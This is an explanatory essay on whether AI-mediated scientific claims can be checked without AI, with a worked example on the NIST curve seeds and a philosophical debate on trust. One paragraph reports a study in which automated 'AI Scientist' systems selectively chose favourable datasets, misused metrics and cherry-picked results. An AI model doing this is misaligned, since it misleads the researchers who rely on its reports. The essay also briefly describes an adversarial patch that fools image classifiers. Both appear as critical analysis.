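# Verifying scientific facts without AI tools

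## What it means to check a claim without AI

Scientific verification means finding out whether a claim about the world is true by measuring, calculating and comparing the result with what others have found. Scientists now do a growing part of that work with machine learning, which uses computer programs whose behaviour comes from patterns fitted to large amounts of data rather than from rules written by a programmer. These programs predict the shapes of proteins, help to project the climate, analyse data and summarise the literature. In a global survey cited by Issues in Science and Technology (2026), 58% of researchers used AI tools in their work in 2025, up from 37% in 2024, but only 27% believed they had adequate training in them. This reliance raises the question of whether anyone could still establish that the findings are right if the tools were unavailable or people had reason to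 distrust them.

A resident records birdsong in a park, a phone app built on machine learning identifies the bird as a nightingale, and the resident reports that nightingales live there. The report is an AI-mediated claim, which is a claim whose accepted evidence passes through a machine-learning system at some step. Playing the same recording through the same app again is a reproduction, which repeats the original analysis on the original data to see whether the result is the same. Making a new recording the next evening and playing it through the app is a replication, which tests the same claim with newly collected data. (Some disciplines use these two words the other way round.) An AI-free check is a test in which no machine-learning system produces, selects or judges the evidence. For example, a birdwatcher could listen to the song, find the bird with binoculars and compare it with the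 plate in a printed field guide.

A repeated test can still depend on AI. If the app mistakes song thrushes for nightingales, it will probably do so again on the second evening, and both the reproduction and the replication will seem to confirm the report. A check without AI isn't necessarily a good one either, because a novice with a field guide may well identify birds less accurately than the app.

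### One person, a group, or anyone at all

Whether humans can still check a claim often depends on whether the question is about one person, a group, or what would be possible with enough time and money. For example, testing the predicted function of a protein requires making the protein and trying it in a living system. Few individuals have the skills and equipment for every step, but a laboratory does. Long before machine learning, individual scientists could not check every claim themselves and took most of each other's results on trust, so the comparison between relying on AI and relying on human experts starts from that fact.

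A check that is possible in principle may never be done. A team could read every paper that a language model screened for a review, but if the reading takes years and no funder pays for it, the claim stays unchecked. Checking also requires that the samples or raw data survive and that somebody still knows how to work with them.

In *Thinking & Doing Science in the Age of AI*, Noble (2026) observes that peer reviewers cannot verify AI models by reproducing them, so they rely on the authors' descriptions and, where appropriate, on comparisons with other published models. Noble, a biomedical engineer who chaired the Royal Society's working group on AI in science, counts approval to share and access data among the greatest barriers in such research. Much of what stops a reviewer is therefore a lack of access and labour, and a group with the data, code and computing time could check more.

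Being able to check claims without AI can also mean being able to check any one claim or being able to check all of them. A laboratory might be able to test any one prediction in a database, while all the world's laboratories together could not test them all. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026) raises the question of which predicted protein structures get validated, since predictions vastly exceed experimental capacity.

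### Grades of freedom from AI

How free a check is from AI depends on where machine learning enters it.

| Where machine learning enters | Example | AI-free check? |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | A chemist weighs a product and works out the yield on a calculator | Yes |
| Only in proposing the claim | A language model suggests that a known drug kills a parasite; a laboratory doses infected cells and counts the survivors through an ordinary microscope | Yes |
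| Inside the instrument or the software | The microscope's software uses a trained model to sharpen the image before anyone counts | No |
| In judging the result | A language model reads the laboratory's data and decides whether the drug worked | No |

A check still counts as AI-free if a model only suggested the claim, because the source of a claim doesn't affect whether a later test supports it. But if the measuring instrument uses machine learning, people are comparing the claim partly with a model's output, and they may not know that the instrument contains a model.

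The word "selects" in the definition matters as much as "produces". *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* summarises a study by Luo and colleagues (2025) of two open-source "AI Scientist" systems, which automate research from start to finish. They found favourable test datasets chosen selectively, overlap between training and test data, misused metrics and results picked out after the fact. Someone reading only the finished paper could easily miss these faults, and finding them required the logs and code of the whole run. So reading an AI-written paper closely and approving it is not an AI-free check, because the system has already selected the evidence the reader sees.

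Ordinary computers count as AI-free. Excluding them would leave very little of modern science checkable, but the stronger reason is that people can check how a conventional program works. A person wrote each rule in it and can say what the rule is for. Somebody else can read the rule, work an example by hand, or write a second program from the same description and compare the outputs. A trained model also consists of arithmetic that a person could in principle do by hand, but doing so would explain little. Training set the model's millions or billions of numbers, and nobody can say why most of them have the values they have. Such a process is opaque, meaning that the people who rely on its output cannot follow its steps. Noble argues that this opacity makes researchers more willing to accept a wrong conclusion from an AI system, particularly one that matches their hypothesis.

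The boundary between AI and ordinary computing is not perfectly sharp. A straight line fitted to data has two parameters that come from the data, but it counts as ordinary computing because anyone can recompute and interpret both. Large conventional programs, such as climate models, also blur the boundary because no single person follows every line of code. But people can still read the code, and different people can answer for different parts.

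Code that a language model wrote is harder to classify, because it may run like any other program, with no machine learning in it. It seems reasonable to count such code as ordinary software only after a person has read it and tested it without AI. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) describes scientists testing code by running it on a sample dataset small enough to inspect and checking the output. This catches many mistakes, though perhaps not the most common kind. In a study by Tambon and colleagues (2025), cited in *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm*, 35% of the model-written code was less robust than human-written code, and missing conditional checks caused over 90% of the deficiencies. These checks handle unusual cases, such as an empty field, which a small, tidy sample may not contain.

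### A claim found by AI and checked without it

In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that its model Claude had worked out where certain numbers in a cryptographic standard came from. This is an example of AI proposing an explanation and a person testing it.

Elliptic-curve cryptography secures much of the web. It uses points on a curve of the form

*y*² = *x*³ − 3*x* + *b* (mod *p*),

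where "mod *p*" means keeping only the remainder after division by a large prime number *p*. Its security rests on a calculation that is easy in one direction and impractical in reverse. As Cook (2026), in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, explains, nearly every value of *b* should be safe as far as anyone knows, but in principle somebody could engineer a weak one. When the US standards agency NIST published its curves in 2000, it gave for each a 20-byte number called a seed. Putting the seed through SHA-1, a function that scrambles any input into an output of fixed length, yields the value that defines *b*. The scrambling stops a designer from choosing *b* directly. It does not stop a designer from trying seed after seed until a weak curve turns up, so it mattered where the seeds had come from.

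The seeds for the NIST elliptic curves came from the National Security Agency (NSA), which did not explain or justify them, according to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026). There was some reason for suspicion, since the NSA had put a backdoor into a random number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG. Jerry Solinas, the NSA employee who generated the seeds, recalled hashing a joke sentence in English but could not remember it. He died in early 2023, and later that year the cryptographic engineer Filippo Valsorda offered a bounty for the answer. *Anthropic's Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* (Faridi, 2026) reports that an Anthropic employee gave the problem to an internal research version of Claude without mentioning the joke sentence, and the model solved it in under 30 minutes. The seeds had not come from a sentence but from drand48, a standard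 random number generator, started from the computer's clock.

Before paying the bounty, Valsorda tested the answer by rewriting the procedure from scratch in the programming language Go (Valsorda, 2026, *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*).

1. Take a moment in 1997 or 1998, expressed as the number of seconds since the start of 1970, and use it to start drand48.
2. Draw bytes from the generator one at a time, in groups of twenty.
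3. Treat each group as a candidate seed. Derive the curve from it by the rules of ANSI X9.62, the industry standard for these curves, and discard the seed if the curve is not valid.
4. Compare the seeds that survive with the published ones, and keep going, since some starting times produced several curves.

The generator uses only school arithmetic. It holds a number *X* and at each step replaces it with the remainder when 25214903917 × *X* + 11 is divided by 2⁴⁸. Started at 871696354, which stands for 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997, it produces its first valid seed on the 876th attempt, but NIST never published that seed. The next valid seed comes on the 1,842nd attempt. It begins with c49d and is the seed of P-256, one of the most widely used curves, which has been in the public standard since 2000. Six starting times between May 1997 and April 1998 produce ten published seeds in this way.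 Five belong to the NIST curves of the form above, and five to other curves from ANSI X9.62.

Coincidence cannot explain the matches. If someone tried every second of 1997 and 1998 (about 2²⁶ of them) and the first 8,192 (2¹³) candidates from each, the chance of hitting one particular 160-bit seed by luck would be about one in 2¹²¹, a number with 37 digits. That is why nobody who runs the check has to trust Claude or Anthropic. Finding the answer meant guessing the right kind of procedure and searching through many possibilities, but testing it takes only the starting times, the published seeds, the two public standards and a normal computer. The curve calculations were barely possible in 1997, but off-the-shelf software now does them in minutes. Valsorda does not say whether an AI assistant helped with the Go code, but the procedure is short enough for anyone in doubt to program it without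 one.

In the terms above, this was a reproduction, with fresh code and the original data. A replication was impossible because the NSA generated the seeds only once. People have verified the finding but don't yet understand all of it. Valsorda had to add two rules that no document mentions. One rejects curves whose order, the number of points in the group used for encryption, has too many binary digits. The other is still unexplained. The six starting times yield 21 valid seeds, but only ten match published ones, and none of the explanations Valsorda and the Anthropic team tried fits the gaps.

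The conclusion about security needs a further step, which a reader can follow on paper. The most specific attack anyone had described, by the cryptographers Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange, assumed that the NSA could choose from 2⁷⁰ seeds. Taking the first 16 suitable candidates from each second in a two-year period gives only about 2³⁰, far too few to steer towards a small class of weak curves.

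### Why proofs are easier to certify

The seed question was a factual one about what somebody did in 1997, and an exact answer was already in print to compare with. Few empirical claims have such an answer. Mathematics is the one field where a comparably decisive check is routinely available, because mathematicians can write a proof in a formal language such as Lean. Lean's kernel, a small conventional program, then tests whether each step follows by fixed rules from what came before. The kernel contains no machine learning, so the check is AI-free even when AI wrote the whole proof. People still have to make sure that the formal statement means what they think it means.

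Researchers have begun trying to extend this method to other sciences, and their designs show its limits. *Self-verifiable LLM-driven science and why it needs human researchers* (2026) describes a system in which an AI lists the assumptions missing from a scientist's input, the scientist approves or rejects each one, and the AI then writes the deduction in Lean for the kernel to check. The sensitive decisions all concern the assumptions, which Lean takes as given. Suppose a pharmacologist derives a safe dose from the rate at which the body clears a drug. Lean can certify the derivation but not the clearance rate, which somebody has to measure in patients.

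Empirical claims cannot be checked by a kernel, the small program that verifies proofs in a proof assistant. Checking one takes an experiment, an observation or a search through records. Each of these has its own errors and costs, and producing claims faster does not make checking them cheaper.

### How far science already runs through AI

*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a joint study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, combined a survey of more than 600 scientists with 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models and an inventory of over 2,600 specialised scientific models. Nearly half of the scientists use AI every day. They report saving nearly seven hours a week on average, most of which goes back into research, but they also report a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and substantial time spent verifying AI output.

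Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, reports that about 44% of the 637 scientists surveyed said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years towards later stages, such as physical experiments and data collection, and 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. Among those who save time with AI, 89% spend more than a tenth of the saved time checking its output, and 46% spend more than a quarter. Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, reports 88% rather than 89%, and adds that scientists in the health and life sciences spend the largest share of their saved time on validation, which in those fields means work at the laboratory bench.

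These figures need some care because the respondents were estimating their own time and came from the United States and Britain, through online panels that may have over-represented frequent users of AI. Two of the three institutions behind the study also build AI systems. Scientists can also use AI without making AI-mediated claims. For example, a chatbot that polishes a manuscript's English doesn't change the evidence. The specialised models matter more here because their output can become evidence. Codreanu and colleagues find that scientists use them for predictions, data generation and classification, and that the surveyed scientists use them about as much as coding assistants.

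Time spent checking a claim may be spent on checks that use AI. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to OpenAI's ChatGPT. They found that the scientists followed up on the output after about a third of their requests, asking ChatGPT to clarify, check or revise it. The messages do not record checks that the same scientists made at the bench or on paper, so the study could not count those.

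The backlog is the firmer sign of strain, and the institutions that build or study these tools largely agree on its cause. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls validating the coming wave of AI-generated ideas the biggest question for policymakers and science funders. Imperial College London's *Science’s biggest AI challenge isn’t discovery* points out that laboratory experiments, clinical trials and peer review cannot easily grow as fast as the number of ideas. Codreanu told Gamble that AI might help manage the backlog by scoring hypotheses for feasibility, novelty and expected value. A laboratory using these scores could still test each claim without machine learning, but a model would have influenced which claims were tested.

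## Whether relying on AI differs from relying on human experts

Philosophers call scientists' reliance on one another's results epistemic dependence, which means believing something because others have good grounds for it, without holding those grounds oneself. If it is reasonable to depend on colleagues in this way, it may be equally reasonable to depend on a well-tested machine-learning system, and science would then lose nothing new by accepting AI-mediated claims. The argument has three premises:

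1. No scientist checks more than a small part of what they believe.
2. It can be rational to believe things that one has not checked.
3. Depending on an AI system is the same kind of dependence as depending on a person.

Few philosophers of science dispute the first two. Most of the disagreement is about whether AI really is a case of the same thing.

### Why scientists depend on one another

*Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig 1985) gives the standard illustration of the first premise, a physics article with 99 authors. They fired a beam of photons into a bubble chamber to measure how often it produced short-lived "charmed" particles. According to William Bugg, one of the authors, the team spent about 50 person-years on the equipment and another 50 on collecting data. Five regional groups then measured 300,000 interesting events to isolate 47 that involved charm. Many of the authors would not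 have known how the team arrived at a given number in the article. All were experimentalists, so none could have made the changes to theory that the result might require. A physicist repeating all the work alone would have finished long after the result was obsolete.

To defend the second premise, Hardwig considers two people, A and B, and a claim *p*. A has evidence for *p*. B does not, but has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe *p*. Hardwig argues that B's belief is rational even if B could never follow A's evidence. Someone who refused to rely on experts would end up with cruder and less tested beliefs. However, B may reasonably refuse to defer to an expert who is biased or lying.

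Hardwig adds that a chain of people relying on one another must end "with someone who possesses the necessary evidence", a condition that matters a great deal for AI. This is because B's reasons are about A and add nothing to the case for *p* itself. In the physics experiment, the evidence was spread over many people, but somebody held each part of it.

It is less clear where the chain ends for AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. A biologist who takes a structure from the AlphaFold database is usually relying on a prediction for a protein whose shape nobody has measured.

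### Nobody who understands the network

Koskinen (2023), in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, argues that relying on AI is a new situation. Koskinen starts from the widely held view that science needs trust as well as reliance. People can betray our trust, as a colleague does by inventing data, but a thing we merely rely on, such as a centrifuge, can only disappoint us. Scientists cannot repeat all of their colleagues' work, so they have to trust those colleagues to be honest and careful. Training, peer review and good records give them grounds for this trust.

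A biologist who doesn't know how a microscope works could learn, or can trust the people who designed and built it, because they understand it and can answer for it. Koskinen argues that no such people exist for many AI systems. Even a large network's developers cannot follow how it reaches its output. Koskinen calls these systems "essentially opaque", a term from the philosopher Paul Humphreys, which means that humans, given their nature, cannot know everything that bears on the result.

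Koskinen describes an experiment in which Brown and colleagues (2018) designed a small, colourful patch that makes image classifiers label a picture as a toaster, whatever else is in it. Scientists would notice if a classifier labelled a seagull as a toaster, but they might miss a subtler mistake, and they could not find it by retracing how the classifier reached its result.

Koskinen does not object to a model that only proposes a hypothesis, if people then justify it without opaque systems. Valsorda's test of the NIST seeds was this kind of justification. The dispute is therefore about claims whose evidence includes a model's output.

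Machery (2025) argues in *Science Without Trust* that scientists can work together without trusting each other, as long as they rely on each other. Trusting a colleague's statement means assuming that the colleague has good reasons for it, while relying on the colleague means assuming only that they are able to have good reasons and are trying to. Baseball managers rely on their best batters in this sense, although even those batters miss more often than they hit. Machery discusses a senior scientist who discovered that a postdoctoral researcher had made up exciting results. She can continue doing research without trusting people blindly, by relying on collaborators when she has evidence of their competence and intentions.

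If Machery is right, science could survive with less trust than Koskinen supposes. But this doesn't make AlphaFold equivalent to a colleague, because someone who relies on a colleague in Machery's sense still assumes that the colleague is trying to get things right. It is hard to see what that would mean for a program that outputs the coordinates of atoms.

### Whether responsibility requires understanding

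The most direct reply to Koskinen is that people can take responsibility for things they don't fully understand. *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem* (Peters, 2024) distinguishes two meanings of "taking responsibility" for a system. The stronger requires a person to understand everything inside the system that affects its output, while the weaker requires only the ability to design, monitor and control the system so that it follows accepted procedures and is reliable.

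Peters thinks the stronger standard is untenable. Parents are commonly liable for damage their three-year-old causes, even though they often don't know why the child did it and the child's brain is more complex than any AI system. Scientists don't fully understand their own thinking either, so by that standard they couldn't take responsibility even for their own research. Peters thinks trustworthiness depends on following social and institutional norms, such as training, reporting guidelines and tests of robustness. Developers and independent auditors could apply comparable norms to AI. Peters also worries that Koskinen's view would excuse developers from responsibility for systems whose behaviour results from the developers' own choices.

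Koskinen had anticipated the comparison with human minds. A scientist has to justify a claim publicly before colleagues accept it, and that justification need not resemble the thinking that led to the claim. With an opaque network, people may have only an approximate analysis of what it did. Peters answers that scientists' reasons are often rationalisations after the fact too.

That seems true, but the difference remains. If a chemist guesses a molecule's structure in a dream and then confirms it with measurements, the measurements support the structure regardless of the dream. But an approximate account of how a network reached its output supports the claim only if the network is reliable.

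*Living with Uncertainty* (Peters, 2024), a reply to a further article by Koskinen, suggested that requiring full transparency from AI before trusting its output may be too demanding. This is a fair objection to that standard, but Peters had also acknowledged that developers and scientists had not yet agreed on how to document design choices, test performance and audit models. The argument therefore shows that AI-based science could be as trustworthy as other science, but not that it already is.

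### When reliability is enough

Ortmann (2025), in *Of Opaque Oracles*, replies that scientists can be entitled to rely on an opaque system that nobody understands, provided trustworthy researchers have done adequate empirical work and convincingly shown that the system is reliable in the context in question.

Ortmann's example is AlphaFold2, the version that won the CASP contest in 2020. According to The Skeptic, the contest's organisers ask developers every two years to predict protein structures that experimenters have determined but not yet made public. AlphaFold2's predictions were often close to the measured structures. Durán defends a similar position, computational reliabilism, on which a reliable algorithm justifies its output. People judge the algorithm's reliability from indicators such as formal methods, performance metrics and the competence of experts.

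Koskinen objected that an earlier version of Durán's theory describes scientific practice well but leaves out responsibility. Ortmann's second condition partly meets this objection. People still trust other people, but they trust those who tested the network rather than someone who understands it. The chain of dependence then ends with people who hold evidence, as Hardwig requires. But their evidence is about how often the system is right, and usually not about the particular protein the biologist is interested in.

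This difference matters when a single answer has serious consequences. Schmidt, Putora and Fijten (2025), in *The Epistemic Cost of Opacity*, consider a doctor who relies on an accurate but opaque system. They argue that even when the system's output is correct, the doctor doesn't know that it is, because from the doctor's perspective it could easily have been wrong. The doctor has evidence that the system is reliable, but is still right by luck in this case. Any medical test with a known error rate raises a similar worry, but laboratories often know what makes a conventional test fail and can look for it in a particular patient.

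AlphaFold's database contains over 200 million predicted structures. If 99% of a set that size were right, two million would be wrong, and no one could tell which ones from the overall accuracy rate. AlphaFold's confidence scores for its predictions help, but people have to test those scores too.

### Instruments, experts or something new

Even if scientists are entitled to rely on AI, their grounds may differ from those for relying on other sources. In *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, Duede (2022) accepts that scientists can be justified in relying on deep learning (machine learning that uses networks with many layers), but argues that none of the familiar justifications is sufficient.

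| Source | What normally justifies relying on it | Why this is not enough for a deep network |
|---|---|---|
| Anything with a good track record | It was right in the past | New cases may differ from the test cases in ways nobody can foresee |
| A physical instrument, such as a Geiger counter | A physical process links the reading to the thing measured | A learned mathematical function produces the output |
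| A computer simulation | People know which principles it applies and when they hold | Nobody knows which principles, if any, the network has learned |
| A human expert | Other experts can examine the evidence and reasoning | If the network has reasons, nobody can examine them |

The point about track records matters most for Ortmann's argument. Duede notes that training can produce several networks that score equally well on a test but behave differently in use. Some kinds of data also contain many more rare events than a bell curve would predict, so even a large test may miss many important cases. If people could see which principles a network had learned, they could judge where it was likely to fail.

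Seventeenth-century astronomers had good reasons to rely on their telescopes, even though they did not know why the lenses magnified. Duede argues that once astronomers had found the conditions under which a telescope worked, the behaviour of light ensured that it would keep working under those conditions. A neural network has no comparable physical link to the proteins or galaxies it describes.

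In *Does the no miracles argument apply to AI?*, Rowbottom, Peden and Curtis-Trudel (2024) take a more optimistic view of track records. They start from a well-known argument in the philosophy of science, that the best explanation of science's predictive success is that its theories are approximately true. They argue that if this argument is sound, a similar one applies to systems such as AlphaFold2, whose success suggests that they accurately represent important aspects of the world. On this view, good results on varied and unfamiliar proteins would be some reason to expect good results elsewhere. The strength of that reason depends on how varied the tests were.

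Duede concludes that deep learning needs a new kind of justification, in which scientists observe and experiment on the model itself, much as they would on a natural system. If so, relying on AI is not strictly the same as relying on people or instruments. It could still be rational, but experience with experts and microscopes cannot settle how much to rely on AI.

### Whether a prediction can be knowledge

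AlphaFold also raises the question of what it means for science to know something. Zakharova (2024), in *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science*, presents three plausible claims that cannot all be true:

1. AlphaFold can produce scientific knowledge.
2. A prediction that nobody has confirmed empirically is scientific knowledge only if it follows in the right way from a theory, law or mechanism that is itself scientific knowledge.
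3. Scientific knowledge cannot be strongly opaque, meaning that no human knows it or has any way of accessing it.

The first claim is plausible because scientists use AlphaFold's predictions in their work, mostly without testing them. Zakharova supports the second by pointing out that astronomers know Halley's Comet will return in 2061 because their theory implies it. Good odds alone are not enough, since a person who holds one of a million lottery tickets doesn't know that it will lose. The third claim seems plausible because it would be odd to call the contents of a sealed box of information scientific knowledge if the box fell from the sky and nobody could open it.

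Zakharova keeps the first two claims and gives up the third, that no known general theory of how proteins fold yields AlphaFold's predictions. Giving it up requires AlphaFold to contain a general principle of protein folding that science knows but no human does. Zakharova draws here on the philosopher Alexander Bird's theory that scientific knowledge belongs to science as a social enterprise. According to Bird, an output can count as knowledge without being in anyone's head if it states something, if mechanisms make it likely to be true, and if people or systems can use it in further work.

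The weakest part of the argument is its appeal to a hidden principle. Zakharova acknowledges that AlphaFold may have learned shortcuts that don't reflect how proteins really fold, but leaves that question aside. A simpler option would be to relax the second claim so that well-tested methods could produce knowledge without a known theory. Zakharova rejects this because it only repeats the starting point, that the outputs are reliable. But reliability may matter most for checking claims, and people can measure it without deciding whether AlphaFold contains a principle.

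It is also not clear that scientists generally take the predictions at face value. The AAUP-NC Genuine Intelligence Project, a blog critical of claims about AI, cites a survey by Hill and Stein in which only 6% of structural biologists said they usually or always trusted AlphaFold's results. But structural biologists are the scientists best able to measure structures themselves, so those in other fields may be less cautious.

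### Knowledge that passes to nobody

Heidari and Mohseni (2026) argue for a further difference in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*. They consider depending on an expert acceptable because someone in the community still understands the matter, and others can question that person and hold them accountable. If no human understands an AI system's output, the community has a gap in its understanding. Heidari and Mohseni grant Ortmann that reliability may be enough for knowledge, but they hold that science also aims at understanding.

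They therefore distinguish a verified finding, which people have checked by accepted methods, from an understood finding, which people can also explain, defend and contest. They don't want to ban the use of findings that are only verified. Doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without fully understanding how it worked.

Science has always involved some loss of understanding. Few physicists can derive the results their instruments rely on, and few researchers could do by hand what their statistical software does. Heidari and Mohseni give two reasons why AI may be different. First, when scientists stopped doing a task in the past, the knowledge usually passed to other people, such as toolmakers, specialists and teachers, but AI can take over a task without anyone holding the knowledge it displaces. Second, earlier tools automated particular steps and left people to judge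 the results, whereas AI can carry out the whole process, including the checking and criticism.

The second reason seems stronger. A biologist who relies on statistical software can ask a statistician to work through a small example. If AI writes the analysis, runs it and reviews it, a mistake can get through with no one in a position to notice. But scientists won't necessarily let AI do all of this, even though it can. Specialists could also keep studying the methods even if most users stopped, as they did with statistics.

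Accountability is a less permanent difference. Heidari and Mohseni point out that current AI systems have no reputation at stake when they make claims, and that a scientific community cannot penalize them as it can its members. They accept that this could change, since communities decide whom to treat as responsible. Even then, they argue, human checks would matter until people could confirm the reliability and aims of AI systems without relying on AI.

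Mathematicians have already had a dispute of this kind over the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any map so that regions sharing a border differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976. They showed that every map must contain at least one of a long list of arrangements of regions, and used a computer to check that none of these could occur in a smallest counterexample. There were too many cases for anyone to check by hand. Mathematicians argued about whether the pair had proved the theorem or had merely shown that it was true. Heidari and Mohseni say that the proof won acceptance partly because people had designed its strategy and could understand both the strategy and the program that checked the cases.

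This gives each side some support. Mathematicians accepted a result that no individual could check by hand, which is the kind of dependence Hardwig describes. But they could read the program as well as consider its record of success, and people cannot read a trained network in the same way.

Proofs written by AI fall in between. In October 2026 OpenAI released a large set of new results in mathematics and theoretical computer science, many of them with proofs in Lean. Lean's kernel can certify these proofs even if nobody yet understands the ideas behind them. No kernel can certify empirical claims, so understanding also helps in checking them, because people who know why a result should hold are more likely to notice when it doesn't.

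### Whether AI can test AI

Ortmann's position requires somebody to test the system, which raises the question of whether those tests can use AI. Suppose a laboratory compares predicted protein structures with microscope images that a trained model has sharpened. The comparison is informative only if the sharpening model is reliable for such images, and by Ortmann's standard, somebody must have shown this empirically. If they used a third model to do so, somebody must also have shown empirically that the third model is reliable.

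The sequence of tests has to end in measurements that people can defend without appealing to a trained model. Two models that have been judged right only by each other do not provide that end point. Any particular test can therefore use AI, as long as not every test does. Hardwig similarly requires a chain of authority to end with somebody who has the evidence.

Using AlphaFold as an example, Song (2026) argues that AI predictions are reliable because the models and predictions are connected to other scientific products and communities, not merely because the predictions correspond to external objects. This may describe how scientists gain confidence in a system, and it means that no single experiment has to establish reliability on its own. But agreement among many products is good evidence only if they could have disagreed, and disagreement becomes less likely as more of them rely on similar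 models.

In protein science, AI can be part of the test. Crystallographers can use a structure predicted by a program such as AlphaFold2 as a starting point for interpreting their X-ray data. *The impact of AlphaFold2 on experimental structure solution* (Edich, Briggs and colleagues, 2022) examines the program's effect on this kind of work. The X-ray data still come from a real crystal and can contradict the prediction, so the result has value as a test, but the check is no longer free of AI.

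Testing also has to continue, because Ortmann's standard applies to a given context. A new version of a model, or a new kind of protein, may need a new test. Andreoletti, Mangul and colleagues, in *Trust, Reproducibility, and Progress*, describe a workshop on designing trustworthy evaluations for computational biology, including why it matters that developers make their predictions blind, before they can see the answers. Blind tests need new measurements, so laboratories must still be able to make them.

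Heidari and Mohseni would let AI carry out replications, but they also call for a check that "does not rest wholly on the systems being checked". Such a check could be small compared with the number of claims it supports. If one prediction in a hundred were wrong, a random sample of 300 would contain no errors only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049). A laboratory that tested 300 random predictions without AI and found them all correct would therefore have good evidence that the error rate was below 1%, even for a database of millions. Getting a random sample is difficult, because some proteins are much harder to measure than others, and a model may do worse on those.

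## Why a check should not share the AI's errors

The main reason to check some claims without AI is that a second AI system can make the same mistakes as the first. Two checks are independent if one missing an error does not make the other more likely to miss it. Suppose two birdsong apps from rival companies learned from the same recordings, in which some song thrushes were labelled as nightingales. Each app may be right 95% of the time, but when one wrongly reports a nightingale, the other probably will too. This is a shared error, a mistake that both checks miss for the same reason, so their agreement proves little.

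### What shared errors do to repeated checks

An example with made-up numbers shows how much this can matter. Say that 5% of the errors in a set of AI-mediated claims are invisible to every AI system. Each AI check misses 10% of the other errors, and for those errors the checks are independent of one another. The share of errors that gets past *n* AI checks is then

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1ⁿ.

| Who checks | Errors that nobody catches |
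|---|---|
| One AI system | 14.5% |
| Two AI systems | 5.95% |
| Three AI systems | 5.1% |
| Any number of AI systems | Never below 5% |
| Two AI systems and a person who independently misses 20% of errors | 1.2% |
| Two AI systems and a person who misses 20% of errors, including all those invisible to AI | 5.15% |

The person is a worse checker than either AI system but still catches four-fifths of the errors both systems miss. Even an independent person who missed 80% of errors would bring the total down to 4.8%, lower than any number of AI systems could bring it.

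This benefit disappears if the person isn't independent, because someone who misses everything that AI misses helps about as little as a third AI system. A person can lose that independence by seeing the AI's answer first. Heidari and Mohseni advise researchers to interpret a result themselves before asking an AI to, because the AI's reading would anchor theirs. People and language models can also share errors because models learn from what people have written. If a mistake is common in textbooks, a model may repeat it, and a person who looks up the answer in one of those textbooks will confirm the mistake even though they used no AI.

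People made shared errors long before AI. In 1923 the zoologist Theophilus Painter reported that human cells have 48 chromosomes, and biologists believed this for over thirty years, although many of them looked at the chromosomes themselves. Joe Hin Tjio and Albert Levan then found the correct number, 46. Their check was independent because they prepared the cells in a new way, which spread the chromosomes out more clearly.

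Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a general formula for two checkers. If they accept a false claim with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors, then both accept it with probability

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

If two checkers with error rates of 10% and 5% err independently, 0.5% of false claims will get past both. If the less accurate checker makes all of the other's mistakes as well as its own, 5% will get past both, ten times as many, even though neither checker has become less accurate. In the made-up example, the correlation between two AI checks is about 0.31.

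### How often language models make the same mistakes

Most measurements of shared errors come from giving many language models the same questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, the first with 349 models and 12,032 questions and the second with 71 models and 14,042 questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second. Random choice among the wrong answers would give 13% and 33%.

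The comparison with random choice probably makes the models look more alike than they are, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others, and people also pick those more often. But shared errors can still make a majority vote less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model gave the correct answer on 98.4% of the questions, but that answer often lost the vote.

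These figures describe which mistakes models make when they are wrong, not how often they are wrong together. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how often that happens with nine models from seven developers. For each of 1,000 items, the models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli counted a model as wrong if it disagreed with the majority of 100 human annotators. The models were wrong about a third of the time, so if their errors had been independent, all nine would have been wrong together on fewer than one item, but they were all wrong on 51.

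The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. Under a standard formula from survey statistics, the nine models were therefore worth about 2.2 independent votes (9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39)). When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time. Kohli estimated that ten human annotators would be worth between four and six independent votes, depending on the dataset, so people also shared errors, but less than the models did. That estimate treats the annotators as interchangeable. The comparison may also favour people because the correct answer was defined as what most people said.

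Mathematics problems have answers that don't depend on majority opinion. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 competition problems to 67 models from 21 providers, and all 67 failed on 17 of them (5.2%). With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 3% and 8%. Chen describes such failures with a formula of the same form as the one in the example above, in which all the language models fail on a fixed share of questions and fail independently on the rest.

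Correlations between pairs of models do not determine how large that fixed share is. Suppose three checks each miss half of all errors. In one case, a quarter of the errors escape all three checks, and each check misses a further quarter that the other two catch. In another case, no error escapes all three, but each of the three pairs misses a different quarter. In both cases, any two checks both miss exactly a quarter of the errors, so they are independent and their correlation is zero. For Chen's problems, a standard statistical model based on the correlations between pairs predicted a joint failure rate of about 2%, less than half of what Chen observed.

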